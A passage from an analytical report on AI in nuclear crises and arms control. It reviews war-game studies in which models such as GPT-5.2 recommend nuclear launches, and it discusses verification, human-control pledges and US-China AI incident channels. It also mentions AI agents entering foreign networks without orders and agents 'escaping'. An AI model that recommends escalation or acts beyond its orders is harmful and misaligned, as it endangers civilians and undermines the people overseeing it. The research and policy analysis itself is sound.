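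The figure of under 2 per cent for nuclear use counts single answers, while Payne's figure of 20 out of 21 counts whole games that included tactical nuclear strikes. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two choices on each, or about 31 choices in all. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games (1 − 0.98³¹) would include at least one. The length of the games could therefore account for roughly half the gap between the two figures, and their rules, prompts and rising tension for the rest.

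*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) describes a game that makes nuclear use even more tempting. Only one country has nuclear weapons, and launching them in the last round wins at once with no possible retaliation. Nine models advised that country, 30 times for each combination of three scenarios and four languages. GPT-5.2 recommended a launch almost every time, even when its side was already winning comfortably.

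GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these studies, and its results show how much depends on the set-up.

| What GPT-5.2 faced | How often it reached nuclear use |
|---|---|
| A multiple-choice question about a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| A long game with no announced deadline | 17% of games |
| A game with a deadline | 100% of games |
| One last move against an opponent that could not retaliate | 93–100% of runs |

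Small changes to a prompt can matter nearly as much. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of Touchent's English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. When he added an instruction to the English prompt to do all the reasoning in English, the launch rate was 93 per cent, compared with 37 per cent when the instruction specified Japanese. Some other models launched almost regardless of language, so switching the language of reasoning is not a general remedy. But an army that tested its software in only one language, or with one set of instructions, could badly misjudge how the software would behave in use.

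Models can also answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Jensen and colleagues randomly reordered the options on each run, which should not affect the recommendation. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 per cent of escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

### Whether these results matter if people decide

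In Payne's study, tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of games, and both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons in 95 per cent. The 95 per cent figure attracted wide attention, but it was sometimes reported with a different meaning. King's College London, where Payne works, announced that models had threatened nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of scenarios. Neither of the paper's figures is an estimate of how likely a government with AI would be to start a nuclear war.

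AI Frontiers' commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that such studies test something no government intends to do. It contends that political leaders trust their own judgement and would not give up the most important decision of their lives, and that authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to share power. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. Jensen and colleagues count seven nuclear-armed states that have promised human control in some form, more than SIPRI did.

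Panda and Reddie object instead that treating games between models as war games is a "category error", because the results are evidence about models and not about the people who would fight a war. They also suggest that models escalate because of their training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy cover threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat. Governments publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, while officials usually express their doubts in private, where developers cannot collect them as training data. This explanation is plausible, but they do not test it.

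Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. He and Jensen's team are more concerned about the advice models give. Suppose a staff officer asks a model for possible responses to a blockade, and it recommends a nuclear threat that nobody had considered. The leader still decides, but the discussion now starts from a list of options that includes that threat. If the model is as inconsistent as those in the benchmark, a colleague who asked the same question a minute later might get a list without it.

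The concern is reasonable, since armed forces already use decision-support systems and people often trust machines too much. But none of these studies gave a model's advice to human decision-makers and measured what they did with it. Alarming advice might make a leader more aggressive or stop them trusting the software. A military system would also have its own instructions, documents and tools, so it might behave quite differently from the general-purpose models in the experiments.

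Multiple-choice questions can also make models look more extreme or stubborn than they would be in conversation. Jensen's team let models reject the listed options in a small sample of scenarios, and the models did so in 14 of 24 arms control answers. All 14 answers proposed cooperating under certain conditions, while the original options were only to cooperate or refuse.

### Which causes of escalation the experiments tested

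Overconfidence has the best experimental support. The evidence comes from games with experienced human players and concerns only the belief that one's own side can disable the enemy's nuclear command. Secret AI capabilities might encourage the same belief about other targets, but the games did not test that.

Several results contradict common fears. Participants who learned that their own nuclear command system was vulnerable did not rush to attack. Participants also responded less forcefully to a cyberattack than to a conventional attack with similar effects, and less forcefully to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crew. These findings concern reactions early in a crisis, so they may not hold after weeks of fighting and heavy losses on both sides.

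Speed, a central part of Kissinger's argument, remains largely untested. Payne's games set deadlines in turns, and a model under a deadline had as long to answer as one without. None of these studies examined what happens when two automatic cyber defences strike back at each other, when an attack blinds a satellite that serves both conventional and nuclear forces, or when an AI agent enters a foreign network without orders. Payne's accident rule comes closest to this last case, because the opponent saw an unintended action and could not tell that it was an accident. But the rule always made the action worse, and Payne did not compare responses to accidents with responses to similar deliberate moves.

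Researchers could test the effects of speed and advice directly by giving teams of officials the same crisis, allowing some teams three minutes for each decision and others thirty, and letting half the teams in each group consult a model. The main obstacle is the number of people needed. If advice from a model raised the share of teams that attack from 10 to 20 per cent, researchers would need about 200 teams with the model and 200 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase. With five players per team, that is 2,000 people, more than three times as many as played in the games on nuclear command.

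## What rivals can agree on when capabilities cannot be counted

The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles once each could count the other's launchers. In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison doubted that governments could do the same with AI. Nuclear weapons are physical objects that need large factories, whereas AI advances mostly in people's heads and in laboratories, and outsiders can hardly see where its owners use it. Satellite photographs can show a large data centre but reveal little about the software inside.

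Kissinger and Allison saw other obstacles. Private companies lead the field, so a government would have to bind its firms as well as itself. AI also changes too fast for long negotiations. The talks that produced the missile agreements of 1972 lasted 30 months. In early 2026, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI can handle was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 80-fold in 30 months.

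They still wanted Washington and Beijing to talk. They rejected proposals for a pause or a world authority, because no great power had ever given up a technology it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival. But they noted that the Cold War rivals had told each other how they guarded their nuclear weapons against theft and misuse, since each would be in danger if the other lost control of a bomb.

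### Why inspections can endanger the inspected state

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the main obstacle to arms control is the need for verification, which means checking whether each side is keeping the agreement. Inspectors must learn enough to detect cheating, but not so much that they help their own side attack. If no inspection meets both conditions, rivals keep arming even though both would save money by stopping.

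Suppose an agreement saves each state 10. A state that cheats gains a further 30 if it gets away with it and loses 20 if inspectors catch it. A state no longer expects to gain from cheating once the chance of being caught reaches 60 per cent, because 0.4 × 30 = 0.6 × 20. If inspections that thorough reduce the inspected state's security by the equivalent of 3, it still gains 7 from the agreement. If the loss is 15, the state is better off refusing the agreement, even if it never meant to cheat.

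One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq destroyed most of its banned weapons that year but obstructed United Nations inspectors for much of the decade. It had some reason to fear them. American intelligence reportedly used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services, and in December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed some of those services' buildings. Foreign governments took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had the weapons.

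The trade-off looks very different for missiles, cyber tools and military AI.

| Agreement | What inspectors would need to see | What an attacker could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on missile launchers | Silos, and the number of warheads on a few missiles | Little that satellites do not already show |
| Ban on a type of cyber tool | Any government computer that might hold a copy | Which flaws to repair, and how to copy the tool |
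| Limit on AI in attack drones | The trained software, and proof that every drone carries it | How to fool the software |

Negotiators found ways to make missile inspections safer for the inspected side. Under New START, inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, but the owner could cover them to hide their design. Missiles on trucks were harder to inspect because revealing their locations would expose them to attack. From 1988, American inspectors therefore lived beside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left it, so they learned how many missiles it produced but not where the army took them.

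Even with missiles, which can be counted, a state with few weapons has more to lose from inspection than a state with many. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union photograph each other's territory from the air, and Khrushchev rejected the idea as spying. The flights would have shown how weak the Soviet Union was and where it based its bombers.

Suppose two governments banned software designed to shut down power grids. A copy fits on a memory stick, so inspectors would have to search an intelligence agency's networks, and they still could not prove that no copy remained. They would also see the agency's other tools, which lose much of their value once a rival knows about them. Neither government seems likely to accept a serious inspection.

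A limit on military AI has similar problems. If rivals agreed that attack drones must get a person's approval before firing, inspectors would want to run the software and see what it did. But an inspector who could run it freely could also search it for weaknesses, as researchers did with the Go program KataGo, and work out which camouflage defeats the drones. The owner could also install different software as soon as the inspectors left, so passing an inspection would be weak evidence that the drones still complied.

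Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), that agreements are harder to reach if outsiders cannot tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and if the technology is widespread in the economy. Inspectors then have to look almost everywhere, and they see many secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement. AI has both problems. A missile silo has no civilian use, but a program that recognises trucks could guide either a delivery robot or a bomb.

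### Limits on what states build

No treaty has replaced New START, which expired in February 2026. It limited the United States and Russia to 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads each, and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Both sides stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023.

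In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same. Washington never formally accepted. After the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the Americans did. Either side can drop this promise without notice, and it includes no inspections or data exchange. The treaty's ban on interfering with each other's satellites also lapsed. Each side can still photograph the other's silos, and a 1988 agreement still commits them to announce long-range missile tests in advance.

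President Trump wants a new agreement that includes China. The Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. China says the other two must make deep cuts first. Coe and Vaynman's argument suggests that China may also hesitate because inspections would reveal more about whether a smaller force could survive an attack.

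Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. The leaders also repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Russia had signed a statement containing the same sentence in January 2022, seven weeks before it invaded Ukraine and warned other countries of terrible consequences if they interfered.

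For AI, the most developed proposals would limit the computing used to train large models. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which are physical objects made by a few companies. Yonadav Shavit describes in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) how inspectors could check a rule on large training runs:

1. Governments keep a register of advanced chips and their owners.
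2. Each chip occasionally records a short code calculated from the model it is training. The code identifies the model but does not reveal it.
3. The developer keeps a record of the training run.
4. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and compare their codes with the record. They repeat small parts of the training on computers that both sides trust.

Such a scheme would reduce the trade-off, because inspectors could check how a developer had trained a model without taking a copy of it. The number of chips they need to examine depends on the size of the violation. If a state secretly used 1 per cent of its registered chips for a forbidden run, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of those chips about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If it used 0.1 per cent, inspectors would need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance.

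A sample drawn from the register would not catch unregistered chips. American authorities were investigating suspected chip smuggling in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips Washington allowed it to buy, because it wanted to develop its own. A register based on American companies' sales would miss more of China's computing each year.

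A chip that transmits information about its owner is also a security risk to the owner. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips could be tracked or switched off remotely. Nvidia denied that they had such features, but the concern was plausible because American lawmakers had already proposed requiring location checks on exported chips. If China accepted monitoring hardware designed by an American company, it would have to trust that the hardware did nothing else.

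A working scheme would still cover only part of military AI. It might slow a race towards superintelligence, and so reduce the risk of a sudden shift in power that could tempt a rival to attack. But it would not limit drone guidance, which needs little computing power.

### Rules on use

Governments have found it easier to promise how they will use AI than to limit what they build. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first time China had made this commitment jointly with the United States. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar pledge in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly asked China and Russia to match it.

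Russia did not join Biden and Xi in affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Its nuclear doctrine of November 2024 leaves that decision to the president but does not set out what software may do before or after it. In United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, Russia has argued that existing law is enough and opposed new binding rules. It could perhaps accept the wording Biden and Xi used without changing much. If officers make the final choice in Perimeter, its system for retaliating after the leadership is dead, then people arguably remain in control.

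The pledges also differ in what they cover. Britain, France and the United States promised human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" could include analysing a warning. Biden and Xi referred only to the decision itself, so a state could let software detect an attack, judge how serious it is and recommend a response, and still keep the promise if a president made the final decision. The false alarm of 1983 showed that the analysis of a warning can matter as much as the final order.

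Two years later, Trump and Xi appeared to go further. Bessent said in a television interview on 20 November 2026 that they had agreed in Shenzhen that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". This would extend human control from nuclear weapons to conventional war. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, so the interview is the only public source for it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough.

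Suppose China sent 500 drones against a Taiwanese air base. An officer might approve each target, or approve the whole attack once and let the drones choose their targets. Both involve a human in a major military action, but only the first would let a person catch a mistaken target. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

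The American and Chinese governments have used different definitions before. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not always mean that a person must approve each shot. In a 2022 paper for the United Nations talks, China suggested banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. Among the features it listed for these weapons was that nobody could stop them once they had started. A drone with an off switch might fall outside such a ban, even if its operators rarely used the switch.

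More than 50 governments, but not China or Russia, have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023. Endorsing governments promise, among other things, to test military AI systems throughout their working lives, train the people who use them, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding. Its first version included a commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, but the United States left this out of the version that other countries endorsed in November 2023.

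The declaration is more useful within an alliance than between rivals. An ally that tests its drones properly is less likely to hit friendly troops, and allied officers can compare methods without much fear of helping an enemy. Reuters reported in February 2026 that 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in Spain signed another statement on military AI, but the United States and China did not.

Rules on how a capability is used are easier to check when a violation leaves a victim who can investigate it. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online to help its companies. The security company FireEye found in 2016 that intrusions by the Chinese groups it followed had fallen sharply. But the fall had begun in 2014, before the agreement, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. Companies could search their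 own networks for evidence of theft, but no foreign government can inspect how China prepares a nuclear order.

### Channels for explaining incidents

States can also agree on how to explain an accident. In 1972, after years of dangerous encounters at sea, the American and Soviet navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It required captains to keep clear of each other, use agreed signals and not point their guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Officers from the two navies met every year to go through complaints. The agreement did not limit the number of ships, so neither side had to inspect anything, and any captain could see whether the other side was following the rules.

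In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an equivalent for autonomous systems, the International Autonomous Incidents Agreement. It might require an uncrewed ship to keep a certain distance from crewed vessels, or to carry a mark showing that nobody is aboard. This would help commanders who cannot tell whether an odd manoeuvre is a threat or a software fault. A rival could check the ship's conduct at sea without examining its software.

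More detailed rules would be easier for an opponent to exploit. If China announced that its drone boats always turn away at 500 metres, an American captain could push them off course by steering towards them. States would therefore have reason to publish rules for ordinary patrols but not for combat. Even with the Incidents at Sea Agreement in force, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea in February 1988 because the two governments disagreed about whether the Americans had the right to be there.

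The United States and China have begun to build a channel for AI incidents. At a summit in May 2026, they agreed to hold official talks on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). Officials held the first dialogue that September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a separate channel for incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with another round due in November.

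ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical apart from the name of the technology. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's State Council called them the "AI Dialogue". Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed to use the new term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

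The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so using both terms need not cause trouble, but an unclear definition of an incident could. If a Chinese company's AI agent enters an American hospital's network by mistake, Beijing might see it as a matter for the company, while Washington expects a call within the hour.

In a November speech reported in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said the channel should let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release. This resembles the Cold War exchanges that Kissinger and Allison described, in which rivals shared methods of preventing accidents while still competing. Comparing tests involves a small trade-off, because a developer can also use a good test for dangerous abilities to measure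 and improve those abilities.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that on 17 November the next round of talks was still to come, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Such details can be decisive. In January 1995 Norway launched a rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia weeks earlier, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and President Yeltsin's aides brought him the case used to authorise a nuclear response.

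The armed forces are negotiating separately. In September the two governments also promised a memorandum on preventing and handling military crises, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) said the militaries would sign it as soon as possible. Their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reported that naval officers then met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to review the rules for encounters between ships and aircraft.

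The memorandum has moved slowly. *SCMP*, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's summary of reporting from Hong Kong, says that Beijing was keen to sign but that the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about what it should cover. It also cites experts who consider the existing naval talks suitable for dealing with a collision but not a crisis over Taiwan or nuclear weapons. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* says that Xi proposed another crisis communication mechanism at the Shenzhen summit that would include Russia.

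These channels might not cover an intrusion by AI agents during a military crisis. Bessent set up the AI dialogue with Vice Premier He Lifeng, his counterpart in the trade talks, while defence officials run the crisis working group. If American agents strayed into a Chinese military network, Treasury officials might know it was an accident before any word reached the Chinese officers deciding how to respond.

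### Whether talks are worth having without verification

Sceptics object that a promise nobody can check restrains only the side that keeps it. Dodge and Hochberg argue that China would cheat on any limit on AI. The Soviet biological weapons programme gives this argument some support, because it grew after President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969. The United States also has journalists, courts and an opposition that might expose a broken promise, while a Chinese official who exposed one would face far greater danger.

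This objection is strong against limits on what states build, but weaker against the arrangements of 2026, which do not limit anything either country is developing. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead and that the understanding on human control would not affect the competition.

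China's past conduct also raises doubts about whether anyone would answer. After the collision near Hainan in 2001, the American ambassador could not reach senior Chinese officials for hours. China cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022 because the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In February 2023 its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Beijing has tended to treat contact as a favour it can withdraw, so a channel is least reliable when tension is highest.

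A message can still be informative when the receiver cannot verify it. In June 1967, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. The United States sent carrier aircraft towards the ship, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that their only purpose was to investigate. Although Soviet officers could not check his intentions, they could watch whether the aircraft did what he had said.

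A warning about a cyber incident can also be believable because it helps the victim end the intrusion. Suppose a company's AI agents break into a foreign ministry's network by mistake, and the company's government warns the ministry before anyone there has noticed. A government that had ordered the intrusion would rarely send such a warning, because the ministry would then search its network and remove the intruders.

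Suppose the ministry's government would otherwise think an intrusion equally likely to be deliberate or accidental. If a warning precedes discovery in 60 per cent of accidents but only 5 per cent of deliberate intrusions, a warning lowers the chance that the intrusion was deliberate from 50 to 8 per cent. An apology sent after discovery is much weaker evidence of an accident, because a guilty government would be almost as likely to send one as an innocent one.

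The channel also makes silence more suspicious. In the same example, if the ministry discovers the intruders without having received a warning, the chance that the intrusion is deliberate rises to 70 per cent. No early warning would come in 40 per cent of accidents, perhaps because the company did not yet know what its agents had done. Governments could reduce the problem by requiring companies to monitor their agents and report an escape within hours. If early warnings then came in 90 per cent of accidents, silence would put an innocent government under suspicion in only 10 per cent.
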